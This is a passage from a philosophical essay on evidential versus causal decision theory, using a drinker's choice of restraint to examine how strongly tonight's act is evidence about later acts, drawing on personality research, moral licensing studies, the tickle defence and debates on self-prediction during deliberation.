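Seymour Epstein answered the sceptics in 1979 by looking at averages instead of single acts. Someone may be a little more assertive than usual one day and a little less the next, but these variations tend to cancel out over many occasions. A person's average behaviour is therefore much easier to predict than any single act.

Larsen, in *Temporal Stability and Cross Situational*, found this pattern in 3,512 reports that 42 people gave about their feelings at random moments, about 84 each. Single responses were rarely very consistent, but average levels were highly stable over time and consistent across situations. People who were more consistent across one pair of situations also tended to be more consistent across others. A single value of d for everyone may therefore be too high for some people and too low for others.

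High and low correlations can describe the same people. If any two single choices correlate at r, a standard formula from test theory, the Spearman–Brown formula, gives the correlation between two separate averages of k choices each:

correlation of averages = kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

If single choices correlate at r = 0.3, averages of 10 choices correlate at 3/3.7 = 0.81. The higher figure doesn't show that EDT's threshold of 0.5 has been met, because the drinker is comparing one choice tonight with one choice next week, and for those d is still 0.3.

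In the best-known summary of research on past behaviour, Ouellette and Wood combined the results of 64 studies, 16 of which gave a correlation between past and future behaviour. The average correlation was 0.39. For things people can do daily or weekly in a stable setting, such as wearing a seat belt or attending class, it was 0.59. For things they can do only once or twice a year in a changing setting, such as giving blood or getting a flu shot, it was 0.27. Each of the last two averages is based on only five results.

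The 0.59 can't stand in for d, although a d that high would be enough for EDT to favour restraint. In the typical study, people reported how often they had done something over a period of between two weeks and a year, and then reported again a week or two later. These answers are totals over many choices. If each total covered 14 daily choices and was accurate, the averaging formula shows that a correlation of 0.59 between totals requires a correlation of only about 0.09 between single choices. The true figure for single choices could well be higher, because people misremember and the answer scales were coarse.

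The studies also bear on why past behaviour predicts future behaviour. Ouellette and Wood estimated how much past behaviour and people's stated intentions each contribute when the other stays fixed:

| Kind of behaviour | Contribution of past behaviour | Contribution of intention |
|---|---|---|
| Daily or weekly, stable setting | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Once or twice a year, changing setting | 0.12 | 0.62 |

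If we already know whether a person intends to vote or get a flu shot, we learn little more from her past behaviour about whether she will. Past behaviour is more useful for predicting seat belt use, even when we know her intention. Ouellette and Wood think habit explains this, because repeating an act in a stable setting makes it nearly automatic.

If they are right, part of the correlation is causal, and CDT would count that part. But one more evening will hardly change a habit that took years to form, so the causal effect of tonight's choice could be tiny even if habit explains most of the correlation. The estimates also don't establish that habit is the explanation. Past behaviour would also have extra predictive power if people differed in stable ways that the questions about intention didn't measure.

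With newer data, researchers can observe what people do without asking them. *Behavioral Consistency in the Digital Age* draws on 28,692 days of smartphone data from 780 people, covering how often and for how long they used each app. Two days of use by the same person were much more alike than two days by different people. After training on six days of behaviour, a statistical model could pick out the right user from the 780 with 38.5 per cent accuracy based on how long people used each app, compared with about 0.13 per cent for guessing. However, each daily profile sums up many small acts, so it identifies a person far better than any one of those acts would predict another.

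### What a known record does to the link

The values of d so far are appropriate for an observer who knows nothing about the person except what she does tonight. The person herself usually knows much more, because she remembers some of the similar choices she has faced before.

Suppose she remembers n earlier choices, in k of which she restrained herself. Suppose also that the choices are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information and only the totals matter. Laplace's rule then puts the probability of restraint on the next occasion at (k + 1)/(n + 2). Tonight's choice then becomes one more entry in the record:

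- After restraint tonight, the probability of later restraint is (k + 2)/(n + 3).
- After indulgence tonight, it is (k + 1)/(n + 3).

The difference is

d = 1/(n + 3)

The number of times she restrained herself in the past affects the probability that she will do so later, but not how much tonight's choice changes that probability.

| Known record | Later restraint, given restraint now | Later restraint, given indulgence now | d |
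|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.667 | 0.333 | 1/3 = 0.333 |
| 5 of 10 restrained | 0.538 | 0.462 | 1/13 = 0.077 |
| 9 of 10 restrained | 0.846 | 0.769 | 1/13 = 0.077 |
| 90 of 100 restrained | 0.893 | 0.883 | 1/103 = 0.010 |

Someone who has turned down 90 of her last 100 drinks can be fairly sure of turning down next week's. For exactly that reason, tonight's choice tells her almost nothing new. EDT values restraint tonight at 0.79 and indulgence at 1.77, and the gap of 0.98 is nearly the full cost of 1 that CDT would charge her for restraint. (The same slight shift applies to every later choice of the same kind, so it can add up if there are many of them.)

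It may seem suspicious that Laplace's rule starts from the assumption that every rate of restraint is equally likely. As it happens, the assumption gives a d of 1/3 before she has any record, which is within the range of 0.30 to 0.40 from the personality literature. It is also possible to start from a different value. If D is the strength of the link with no record, and people's rates follow a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves that includes the uniform one), then after n known choices

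d = D / (1 + nD)

If D is 0.3, d falls to 0.075 after 10 choices. D can't exceed 1, so a single known choice brings d down to 0.5 or less. On these assumptions, EDT could favour restraint in the running example only for someone with no record.

Other assumptions about people's rates give different answers. Suppose she is certain that she has one of the two coins from the bag, so her rate is either 0.9 or 0.1. If she restrained herself in 9 of 10 earlier choices, she can be practically certain that her rate is 0.9, and d is close to 0. But if she restrained herself in 5 of the 10, the two rates are equally likely and d is still 0.64, so tonight's choice is as informative as if she had no record. She should probably doubt her starting assumption in that case, though, because either coin would produce an even split in 10 choices only about once in 670 times, and a rate near 0.5 would make that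 record much more likely.

### When dispositions change

Exchangeability implies that a choice from ten years ago is as good a guide to next week's choice as one from yesterday. That is hard to believe of someone who has since had children or changed jobs. Asendorpf (1992), in *Beyond stability*, describes a way to detect such changes. Researchers measure a trait in the same people twice, some years apart, and compare the correlation with one taken over weeks or months. If the correlation over years is lower than the short-term one would lead them to expect, and the test measures the trait, people have changed. The method detects only changes relative to others, since people who all became more restrained by the same amount would keep their ranks.

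If her disposition drifts gradually, older choices should count for less. If each earlier choice loses 10 per cent of its weight every time another one passes, the last choice has a weight of 0.9 compared with tonight's, the one before 0.81, and so on. These weights add up to no more than 9, however long her record is, so the record is worth at most nine fresh choices. Putting 9 in place of n gives a d of 1/12, or about 0.08. That is eight times the value for 100 equally weighted choices, but still far below 0.5.

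Sudden changes can have a much larger effect. Suppose a former heavy drinker is always in either a restrained phase or an indulgent one, with a 5 per cent chance each week of switching to the other. Her choices fit her current phase 99 per cent of the time. She has turned down every drink for a long time, so she can be about 95 per cent sure that she is still in the restrained phase tonight.

If she restrains herself again, the probability of restraint next week is 0.94. If she drinks, the phase has most likely switched, and the probability falls to 0.20. So d is 0.74, and EDT favours restraint by 2 × 0.74 − 1 = 0.48. Under the formula for exchangeable choices, tonight's choice would have added almost no information to such a long record. The value of d is sensitive to how closely choices follow the phase. If they match it 95 per cent of the time instead of 99, d is about 0.41 and EDT favours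 drinking.

This seems the best case for treating a single lapse after years of restraint as important evidence, provided she can't tell before she chooses that the phase has switched. If she can feel a relapse coming, taking the drink may add little to what she already knows, as the next section discusses.

### When the situation differs

The link is usually weaker when the two choices are made in different situations. Suppose each person has one rate of restraint at parties and another at home. If the two rates have the same average and variance across people, and their correlation is c, then d between a choice at a party and a choice at home is c times d between two choices at parties. For example, if d between two choices at parties is 0.3 and c is 0.5, d between a choice at a party and a choice at home is 0.15.

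The two averages from Ouellette and Wood, 0.59 and 0.27, fit the idea that stable settings make behaviour more consistent, but they are weaker evidence for it than they seem. The behaviours with stable settings were mostly the frequent ones, so Ouellette and Wood merged the two features. Their comparison therefore can't separate the effect of a stable setting from that of frequent practice.

A present choice can also be stronger evidence about a later one when the situation is new, because the person's record is less relevant. A student who has turned down drinks at home for years may have little idea what she will do among new friends at university. If she will see the same friends again next week, her choice on the first evening is close to the case with no record, and d could be nearer to 1/3 than to 1/103. The value depends on how well her record at home predicts her choices among friends.

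### Moral licensing

The link could even be negative. Moral licensing is the idea that a person who has just done something good feels free to do something worse. In a typical experiment, some people do or recall a good deed while others do something neutral, and then everyone faces a moral choice.

In an early and influential example, published in 2001, Benoît Monin and Dale Miller asked people to choose one of five job applicants, one of whom was clearly the best. For some participants the best applicant was a white woman or a black man, and for the rest it was a white man. The first group, who had a chance to show that they weren't prejudiced, expressed stronger preferences for a man, or for a white person, in a second hiring decision than the rest did.

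Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Licensing via Credentials*, repeated the study online with 932 participants. The effect was close to zero (0.02 to 0.08 standard deviations) when the second decision concerned ethnicity. It was reversed (−0.50 to −0.38) when the decision concerned gender, so people who had been able to choose a woman were less inclined to prefer a man later. Xiao and colleagues also list earlier failures to replicate licensing, including a study that found no sign that buying environmentally friendly products makes people more likely to cheat.

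Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, offer an explanation for the mixed results. They combined 115 experiments with 21,770 participants and compared those in which someone was watching with those in which nobody was:

| | Effect before correction | Effect after correction for publication bias |
|---|---|---|
| Participants explicitly observed | 0.65 | 0.51 |
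| Participants not observed | 0.13 | −0.01 |

The correction allows for the tendency of journals to publish positive results. It matters a great deal here because published experiments had an average effect of 0.26 and unpublished ones 0.02. Rotella and colleagues conclude that licensing is mainly about reputation. People who have shown others that they are good can behave a little worse without harming their reputation, but an anonymous participant at home has no audience. This would explain many of the failures online. It doesn't obviously explain the reversed effect that Xiao and colleagues found for gender, since removing the audience should only remove the licensing effect.

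The evidence for licensing under observation is thin too. It comes from 11 results with 546 participants in total, and plausible values for the corrected effect range from 0.00 to 0.79.

The experimenters decide who gets to do the good deed, so any difference in the second choice is caused by the first. Correlations between people's ordinary choices don't isolate that influence. An effect size of 0.51 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.25, so restraint in front of others might lower the probability of later restraint by about 0.25. CDT would then favour indulgence by 1.5 instead of 1. If character alone contributed 0.3 to d, the total d for EDT would be only 0.05. For someone deciding alone, the corrected effect is about zero, so neither calculation changes.

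Applying any of this to the drink is a further stretch, because Rotella and colleagues included only studies of moral behaviour, such as cheating, giving and discrimination in hiring. Turning down a drink is much more like exercising or resisting sweets, and they deliberately left out studies of that kind of self-control.

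## Whether self-knowledge removes the link

A person who remembers many of her past choices learns little from one more. Someone without such a record can still usually tell by introspection, before she chooses, that she wants the drink and would also like to stay sober. In the early 1980s the philosopher Ellery Eells argued that when a rational person knows her own beliefs and desires, her act gives her no further evidence. Philosophers call this argument the tickle defence. If he was right, d is 0 for her, and EDT favours the drink just as CDT does.

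### The argument from known motives

*Egan and Agents* retells Huw Price's example of a bodily state that comes before a migraine and also makes people eat chocolate. Eating chocolate is then a sign of a coming migraine but doesn't cause it. On the usual reading, EDT recommends that a migraine sufferer who loves chocolate not eat it. A defender of EDT can reply that the state makes people eat chocolate by making them want it. Once the sufferer notices the craving, he already has evidence that a migraine is coming, and not eating the chocolate won't change that evidence.

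The name comes from an imaginary case, described in Huttegger's *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (2023), in which a person feels a tickle in her left little finger exactly when the million is in the opaque box. Once she knows whether she feels the tickle, her choice gives her no further evidence about the money. Real predictors don't cause tickles, but Eells thought that a sophisticated decision maker always has a substitute, the "metatickle", a proposition about her own beliefs and desires.

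Applied to the drink, the argument needs three premises:

1. Her character affects tonight's choice only through her beliefs and desires.
2. She knows those beliefs and desires before she chooses.
3. Once we hold her character, beliefs and desires fixed, nothing else links tonight's choice to next week's.

Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets out this kind of reasoning in probabilities. Let T describe her beliefs and desires tonight, C be the claim that she has a restrained character, and A be restraint tonight. Premise 1 gives

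P(A | T and C) = P(A | T and not C)

Independence works in both directions, so if her character makes no difference to her act given T, her act is no evidence about her character given T:

P(C | A and T) = P(C | not A and T)

By premise 2 she knows T, so these are her own probabilities at the moment of choice. Let L be restraint next week. With premise 3, it follows that

P(L | A and T) = P(L | not A and T)

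and therefore d = 0. (The derivation assumes that both acts still have some probability given T.)

Eells assumes that the agent believes something like premise 1, and that belief determines her value of d. Someone who wrongly thought that her character worked only through her desires would also set d at 0 and overlook real evidence.

She can learn something about next week even if d is 0. Suppose half of people are restrained types, who turn down a drink on 90 per cent of evenings, and half are indulgent types, who do so on 10 per cent. On any evening, 5 per cent of restrained types and 95 per cent of indulgent types have a strong craving. If she has one tonight, the probability that she is the indulgent type is 0.95, and the probability of restraint next week is 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.14. If the three premises hold, that probability is the same whether or not she drinks tonight.

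The argument works in Bluecomb, Wells's name for the game with the blue-eyed players. A player can check her eye colour in a mirror before she chooses, so EDT recommends taking both boxes. The premises are harder to accept for character, because nobody can check their character so easily.

### Partial self-knowledge

Someone who is only fairly sure of her type can still learn from her choice. Take the same two types, and suppose that her two choices are independent given her type. Let p be her probability, before choosing, that she is the restrained type. The formula for d from the previous section becomes

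d = 0.64p(1 − p) / [0.09 + 0.64p(1 − p)]

| Probability that she is the restrained type | Later restraint, given restraint now | Later restraint, given indulgence now | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.07 |

Being 80 per cent sure that she is the restrained type hardly weakens the link. Restraint would raise her confidence only to 0.97, but indulgence would lower it to 0.31, and most of d comes from that drop. EDT still favours restraint, by 2 × 0.53 − 1 = 0.06, but it favours indulgence once she is more than about 83 per cent sure.

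So the tickle defence can change EDT's advice about the drink without perfect self-knowledge, but it requires more than a general impression of oneself. With types this distinct, remembering two evenings of restraint and no lapses would raise her confidence about her type from even odds to about 99 per cent, so her memory may do more than introspection to remove the link.

### Whether she knows her motives

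Premise 2 requires more than her knowing that she wants both to have the drink and to stay sober. She may know this without knowing which desire is stronger, and she may learn that from how she acts.

Suppose that the stronger motive always wins, and that the motive for restraint is stronger on 90 per cent of evenings for restrained types and on 10 per cent for indulgent types. She thinks she is equally likely to be either type, and she has a hunch about which motive is stronger tonight. Whether that hunch is right 80 per cent or 99 per cent of the time, d is 0.64, the same as with no hunch, because her act reveals which motive was stronger and the hunch then adds no further information.

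This result depends on assuming that the act is a perfect guide to the motive. If she acts on the weaker motive one time in a hundred, a 99 per cent reliable hunch is as good a guide as the act, and d falls to about 0.3. How far self-knowledge weakens the link therefore depends on how well she can read her motives compared with how well her act would reveal them. Matching the act as a guide is hard, because people often find out how much they wanted something by seeing what they did.

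In a passage that Huttegger quotes, David Lewis accepted that a Newcomb problem "cannot arise for a fully rational agent", at least if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he objected to the tickle defence partly because he thought decision theory should also guide people who are only partly rational. Something besides her beliefs and desires may influence such a person's choices, or she may be unable to tell how strong those beliefs and desires are before she acts.

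Huttegger replies that every theory of rational choice idealises. CDT, for instance, requires an agent to identify and weigh all the relevant causal relationships, which she may also be unable to do. He thinks we should decide which theory is the better guide by comparing the best version of each, and treat people's ability to follow them as a separate matter. He also cites Robert Stalnaker's point that access to one's own beliefs needn't be conscious. If a belief can be unconscious, so can a belief about that belief, and a person may know what she believes without being able to put it into words.

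These replies support EDT more than they support the claim that the link is gone. Even if an ideal version of EDT agrees with CDT, someone who can't tell how much she wants a drink still has a d above 0, and under EDT she should use that value. Sobel (1986) reports in *Metatickles and Ratificationism* that Eells himself thought it desirable for a decision theory to apply to less sophisticated agents. Stalnaker's point also does little to show that the link is gone for someone whose unconscious knowledge of her desires doesn't affect the probabilities she uses when she chooses.

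### Whether character works only through motives

Premise 1 fails if character also affects how she gets from her desires to an act. Eells considered this possibility and, in a passage that Khan quotes, assumes the agent believes that the common cause has no significant influence on which act she concludes is right, given her beliefs and desires. Whatever made her rational, such as her training and her genes, will have far more influence.

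That assumption is reasonable for the state that precedes a migraine, which has no obvious connection with how someone reasons, but it is much less reasonable for character. Two people with equally strong desires may differ in how long they think before taking a drink, or in whether they consider tomorrow's hangover at all. Such habits are part of a person's character and probably last until next week. If they affect tonight's choice, the choice is evidence about those habits even when the person knows exactly what she wants.

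She might also learn about these habits and include them in T. But T would then have to cover everything about her that both affects tonight's choice and lasts until next week, which would take far more self-knowledge than noticing a craving.

Her character may also affect whether she does what she has decided to do. This matters for Richard Jeffrey's version of the defence, which he called ratificationism. His rule was to "choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen". An option is ratifiable if, supposing she finally decides on it, performing it is at least as desirable as performing any other. Suppose she has decided to stay sober. If that decision already provides all the evidence about next week, actually staying sober adds none, and drinking would be better by 1. Of the two options, only drinking is then ratifiable.

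Sobel discusses a counterexample that Bas van Fraassen suggested to Jeffrey. Two prisoners think alike, and whatever might stop one from carrying out a decision is likely to stop the other. Each prisoner's act is then evidence about the other's even after both have decided. Sobel finds the story implausible because the obvious obstacles, such as a stroke, are unlikely to affect both prisoners at once. But van Fraassen's point fits one person on two evenings much better. If she decides to stay sober and then drinks, she has shown that she doesn't always keep her resolutions, which is direct evidence about what she will do next week. By 1983 Jeffrey no longer thought that ratificationism solved every problem of this kind.

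### Models of deliberation

Eells and Jeffrey both thought that self-knowledge removes the evidential link by the end of deliberation, but neither explained in detail how a person reaches that point. Brian Skyrms built a model of the process. At each moment the agent has some probability of choosing each act. She becomes more inclined towards whichever act currently has the higher expected value. This change in inclination gives her new evidence about the world, which she uses to recalculate the expected values. To represent the tickle defence, Skyrms assumed that the evidential link shrinks to zero as she becomes certain of either act.

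His model can be applied to the drink. Let x be her probability of restraint tonight, and suppose that d = 2.56x(1 − x), which is 0.64 when x is 0.5 and 0 when x is 0 or 1. Deliberation under EDT then goes as follows:

- If she starts at x = 0.5, d is above the required 0.5, so restraint looks better and x rises.
- At about x = 0.73, d has fallen to 0.5 and the two acts look equally good. If x rose any further, indulgence would look better and x would fall back, so she stays there, undecided.
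- If she starts below about x = 0.27, d is already under 0.5. Indulgence looks better, and x falls to 0.

Self-knowledge therefore makes EDT agree with CDT only if she was already leaning strongly towards the drink. Skyrms found the same pattern in Newcomb's problem, where the sticking point is near certainty of one-boxing because even a tiny link favours one-boxing.

Eells replied that a person may feel an urgency to act, which would push her out of indecision. Huttegger objects that a person's preferences don't express how hasty or slow she is to decide, so a theory that relies on this trait is no longer EDT. Urgency also raises a problem for premise 1, because if hastiness is part of her character and affects what she does, then her character has another way of influencing the act.

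Huttegger's own model changes a different assumption by letting the link shrink as the agent learns about her inclinations, however likely she is to choose either act. She may lean towards restraint at first, but she goes on examining herself even when the two acts look equally good, so the link keeps shrinking and she eventually turns towards indulgence. In Newcomb's problem, this process ends in two-boxing.

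EDT's recommendation changes once the link falls below a threshold, which is much higher for the drink than for the boxes. If each round of reflection removed a tenth of the remaining link, three rounds would take d from 0.64 to 0.47, and EDT would favour the drink. In Newcomb's problem with a 90 per cent predictor, d would take 64 rounds to fall from 0.8 to below the threshold of 0.001.

However, the model assumes, rather than shows, that reflection weakens the link. Huttegger accepts that deliberation can continue without producing new information, and that it may not reveal everything that affects a choice. He shows that if reflection does keep revealing the agent's inclinations, EDT needn't leave her stuck as it does in Skyrms's model.

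Even when the link disappears, CDT and EDT reliably agree only if one act is better whatever else is true, as two-boxing is. Khan tests Huttegger's model on a problem without such an act. Death has predicted whether Tereza will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow and will be waiting in the predicted city. She is in Damascus. Fleeing to Aleppo would reduce her utility by 1, and surviving would add 10. In a version of CDT that also models deliberation, she ends up fleeing with probability 0.474. In Khan's main version of the EDT model, the probability that Death is in Aleppo if she stays and the probability that he is there if she flees move towards each other at equal speed. If these start at 0.01 and 0.99, she ends up certain to stay.

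In Sobel's Popcorn Problem, deliberation can remove the link but leave a mistaken belief behind. A man in a cinema is nearly sure that the popcorn has sold out. He also believes that whenever there is popcorn, a message flashes on the screen too briefly for him to notice and makes him go and get some. Going would be excellent evidence that there is popcorn, so EDT favours going. As he leans towards going, he becomes surer that there is some. Eventually, going may add no further evidence, but by then he is confident that there is popcorn, even though he had good reason to think it had sold out.

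Neither difficulty affects the drink example as described so far, because indulging is better by 1 whatever she does later. They would matter if restraint tonight were worthwhile only when more restraint followed, as with the first dose of a treatment that is useless unless she completes it. As she leaned towards starting the treatment, she would become more confident of finishing it, and she could end up far too confident even if there were no link between her decision to start and whether she finishes.

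### When a predictor knows more than she does

A predictor can make the tickle defence harder to use. In one version of Newcomb's problem that Wells describes, the predictor scans the chooser's brain for a neural property that one-boxers tend to have and two-boxers tend to lack. The chooser can't observe this property directly, and knowing her desires would make up for that only if the property affected her choice solely through her beliefs and desires.

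The predictor might also work out the result of her deliberation, including which considerations will occur to her and when she will stop thinking. She could then know every desire that went into the prediction and still not know the prediction until she had decided. Huttegger accepts that screening off can fail if she thinks the predictor knows more than she does about how she makes decisions, and he doesn't think this belief is obviously irrational. But he says she then doesn't act with "integrity", which means choosing only on the basis of her beliefs, her desires and a decision rule she accepts. He regards this as a special case, in which she doesn't expect to be fully effective as an agent. People facing temptation often have that doubt, so the exception may cover many ordinary choices about drinking.

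A track record could help settle whether she is in such a case. Suppose a predictor forecasts the choices of people who have all reported equally strong cravings and equally strong wishes to stay sober. If the forecasts still separate those who will drink from those who won't, the motives these people can report don't screen off the prediction.

This would not by itself show that the link to next week's choice survives, since the predictor may be well informed only about tonight. For d to stay above 0, whatever her self-knowledge misses must also affect next week's choice. A lasting way of deliberating would affect both choices. If she will reason in the same way from the same desires next week, her conclusion tonight is evidence of her conclusion then.

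*Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem* (2009) objects that the tickle defence dismisses Newcomb's problem instead of solving it, because an agent who accepts the defence can't believe the probabilities that define the problem. But the usual stories assume a correlation that would hold whether or not the agent could know the causes of her choice, and the paper sees this as a reason to doubt that anyone could set up such a correlation. According to the paper, Horgan accepts that a version of the smoking problem can avoid the tickle defence, but thinks that it would then be rational to stop smoking, even though stopping wouldn't cause the good outcome.

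She might also be able to choose in a way nobody could foresee. Gallow takes Reuben Stern's work to show that, according to EDT, she should then take both boxes unpredictably, since her choice would give no evidence about the prediction. Similarly, if she could make tonight's choice independently of everything that will shape next week's, d would be 0 for that choice.

In all these cases the link comes from something in her that she might or might not know about. Some links have a different source, and even perfect self-knowledge doesn't remove them. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) discusses a problem called XOR Blackmail, in which a reliable predictor sends a homeowner a letter demanding money only if either her house has termites or she will pay, but not both. Once she has the letter, paying is evidence that her house has no termites, though it can't get rid of any. An agent who follows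 EDT pays even if she knows herself perfectly, because the letter creates the link.

A message could link two evenings in the same way. Suppose she is certain that she is the restrained type, with an independent 90 per cent chance of restraint on each evening, so d is 0. A predictor who is never wrong then tells her that she will do the same thing on both evenings. Her choice tonight now guarantees the same choice next week, so d is 1. If the predictor is fallible, and sends the message in 90 per cent of the cases where it is true and 10 per cent of those where it is false, d is about 0.49, just below what EDT needs to favour restraint.

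## Whether a deliberating agent may treat her own choices as evidence

In Skyrms's model of deliberation, the drinker assigns a probability to restraining herself tonight and revises it as she thinks. Some philosophers hold that she should have no such probability while she is deciding, because what she does is up to her. Even if they are right, her choice tonight might still be evidence for her about what she will do next week, since she might be entitled to predict her later action without assigning probabilities to tonight's options.

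### Probabilities for her present options

Isaac Levi's slogan is that deliberation crowds out prediction. Rabinowicz's *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out SELF-Prediction?* separates two versions of this thesis. On the weak version, a person who is choosing gives none of her options a probability of 0 or 1. On the strong version, which Levi and Wolfgang Spohn defend, she gives them no probabilities at all. Other people may still predict what she will do.

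Spohn's simplest argument is that such probabilities would have no role. She chooses the act she likes best, however likely or unlikely she was to choose it. He and Levi also argue from betting. Decision theorists often identify a person's probability for an event with the bets she would accept, so that if 70 cents is her fair price for a bet that pays $1 if it rains, her probability of rain is 0.7. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, applies this to a person's own options. Suppose the drinker prefers drinking tonight by a margin of 1, and someone offers her a bet that pays 10 if she drinks. If its price is P, she has four options:

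| | She takes the bet | She declines the bet |
|---|---|---|
| She drinks | 11 − P | 1 |
| She restrains herself | −P | 0 |

Even if the bet costs 10, drinking with it is worth 1, as much as drinking without it and more than restraint. She should therefore be willing to pay the full 10, so her probability of drinking, as measured by bets, is 1. But Levi holds that an act is no longer an option for someone who is certain she won't perform it. Only acts that she could rationally choose would then count as options, and a theory of rational choice would never rule out any option. To avoid this result, Levi denies that she should have probabilities for her options. He grants that she could have them without contradicting herself if she didn't use them to calculate expected values, but he thinks they would then be useless.

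Rabinowicz replies that she would pay 10 only if she were sure of drinking afterwards. At that price she can gain nothing from the bet, and if she has any doubt, she risks losing 10. Her willingness to bet and drink doesn't imply that she is willing to bet. Similarly, a driver stuck behind a slow vehicle may be willing to swerve and accelerate, but not to accelerate if he might fail to swerve. Levi answers that betting and drinking is, by hypothesis, a single option under her control, so she can have no doubt that she will do both.

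Levi is right about what she can choose, but this makes the bet a poor measure of what she believed before it was offered. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek gives an example without deliberation. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars for it, he would lie awake worrying and his confidence would drop. The bet interferes with the event, but that is no reason to think he had no probability for it beforehand.

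Rabinowicz describes an arrangement that would interfere less, in which the agent agrees on a price for a bet on her drinking without any idea whether she will have to buy or sell it. The agreement gives her no new motive to drink or to refrain. If she follows a cautious rule, choosing whatever has the best worst-case expected value, she will accept the agreement only when the price divided by the prize equals her probability of drinking. This shows that the probability could have some connection with betting, but it doesn't offer a practical way to measure her probability because, as Rabinowicz admits, people are hardly ever so completely uncertain about which side of a bet they will take.

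There are also ordinary reasons to think people have such probabilities. Hájek imagines someone choosing between jobs at two universities when one dean adds $10,000 to the salary on offer. She would naturally think herself more likely to take that job, even while still deliberating. On the strong thesis, her probability for taking the job would vanish when she started to deliberate and reappear when she stopped, although she had learned nothing that undermined it. According to Hájek, the philosopher James Joyce thinks a deliberating person has better evidence than onlookers, because her own will produces evidence that trumps theirs. Rabinowicz adds that a rough estimate of her probabilities can save effort, since she needn't think long about an option that looks unattractive and that she is very unlikely to choose.

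These ordinary reasons don't depend on bets, so Levi's remaining claim is that a probability is useful only if it helps to determine expected values. But someone can accept that claim about choice and still use probabilities to express how unsure she is.

### Probabilities conditional on each option

The dispute matters less to EDT than it may seem, because its formula uses only probabilities given an act, not the probability of the act. The two conditional probabilities that make up d are enough to evaluate the drink, however likely she is to restrain herself tonight.

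Spohn pointed out that the probability of L given A is usually defined as P(L and A) divided by P(A), so if P(A) doesn't exist, neither does the ratio. Rabinowicz answers that a person can have conditional probabilities while lacking some other probabilities, provided that some complete and consistent set of probabilities would fit the ones she has. Hájek prefers to treat conditional probabilities as basic rather than define them as ratios. Levi accepts theories that evaluate options by the probabilities of their consequences given each option, but he rejects Richard Jeffrey's version of EDT because it also assigns probabilities to acts.

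Even the weak thesis has a counterpart in formal work on EDT. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) requires an agent's model of the world to give every possible act a probability above 0, because otherwise she could not work out what would follow if she performed it.

The strong thesis causes more trouble for the probability of later restraint on its own, which CDT uses. Let A be restraint tonight and L restraint next week. If she knows P(L) and the two conditional probabilities, she can work out the probability of her own act:

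P(A) = [P(L) − P(L | not A)] / [P(L | A) − P(L | not A)]

With conditional probabilities of 0.82 and 0.18, a P(L) of 0.6 would give a P(A) of 0.42/0.64, or about 0.66. So if she may not have a probability for tonight's choice, she may not have one for next week's either, unless d is 0. Hájek illustrates this with someone choosing between pizza and Chinese food who believes that he will choose the same way next Tuesday. On the strong thesis, he can't have a probability for next Tuesday's dinner. In the running example, CDT doesn't need P(L), because indulgence is better by 1 whatever P(L) is. In problems where the best act depends on P(L), a causal decision theorist who accepted the strong thesis couldn't determine which act is best.

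Levi uses this kind of calculation to criticize Newcomb's problem. Suppose the record shows that 90 per cent of the people the being expected to take one box did so, and that 10 per cent of those it expected to take both took only one. To find the probability that she will get the million given that she takes one box, the chooser also needs to know how common each prediction is. If they are equally common, she gets the familiar 0.9, but she can also infer that her own probability of taking one box is 0.5. Levi concludes that nobody can face the problem in this form as a genuine decision.

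Deriving d from a predictor's judgement of her type has the same feature, since the derivation starts from how common each judgement is. She could instead estimate d from what other people did on both evenings, without a probability for her own act. But those people's choices on the first evening would also suggest how likely she is to restrain herself tonight, so a follower of Levi has to explain why she may apply the estimate of d to herself but not that probability. The best explanation is probably that she controls tonight's choice but not what it indicates.

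A more radical view threatens the conditional probabilities as well. In a passage that Hájek quotes, Frank Ramsey held that a person's present volition is, for her, irrelevant to any past event. If so, she can't learn anything from tonight's choice about the character she already had yesterday, and the choice can't be evidence about a later action by way of that character. But irrelevance is symmetric, so her past character would also have no bearing on her choice, and Hájek points out that people plainly do have evidence about how they will choose, such as their earlier choices in similar situations. Someone who thinks that 90 refusals in her last 100 choices make a refusal tonight more likely must think that something lasting in her accounts for them. Unless she already knows all about it, tonight's choice is at least slight evidence about it.

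Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, tries to bring EDT and CDT together by making it part of the meaning of causation that beliefs about causes constrain the conditional probabilities an agent uses. He recommends one-boxing in the most supernatural versions of Newcomb's problem, and thinks that evidential decision theorists should agree with causal ones in more realistic cases. The drink looks like a realistic case. If she is sure that tonight's choice won't influence next week's, her d as an agent would on this view be 0, even if an onlooker's were 0.64. (Arif Ahmed argues against giving agents a special perspective of this kind, using bets on whether someone predicted an earlier choice.)

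### Predicting her later action

Levi thinks that a person can predict her own future choices in the same way as she predicts other people's. In a passage that Rabinowicz quotes, Levi says that someone at the first stage of a two-stage problem may well have probabilities for her second choice, given each option at the first. For the drinker, these are the two probabilities that EDT needs. Rabinowicz reports that Spohn seems to have considered extending the strong thesis to future actions, but nobody could plan very far ahead without some expectation of what she will do.

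Another objection is that predicting oneself can be a way of avoiding a decision. In *Being and Nothingness* (1943), Jean-Paul Sartre describes a gambler who has sincerely resolved to stop. When he comes near the gaming table, he finds that yesterday's resolution no longer holds him back and he has to decide again. Richard Moran discusses the case in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001). The gambler can treat his resolution as a psychological fact and ask how strong it is likely to be, or he can ask whether to gamble. If he answers only the first question, he treats his conduct as something that will happen to him. This would be an evasion even if his record were excellent and he concluded that he would not gamble.

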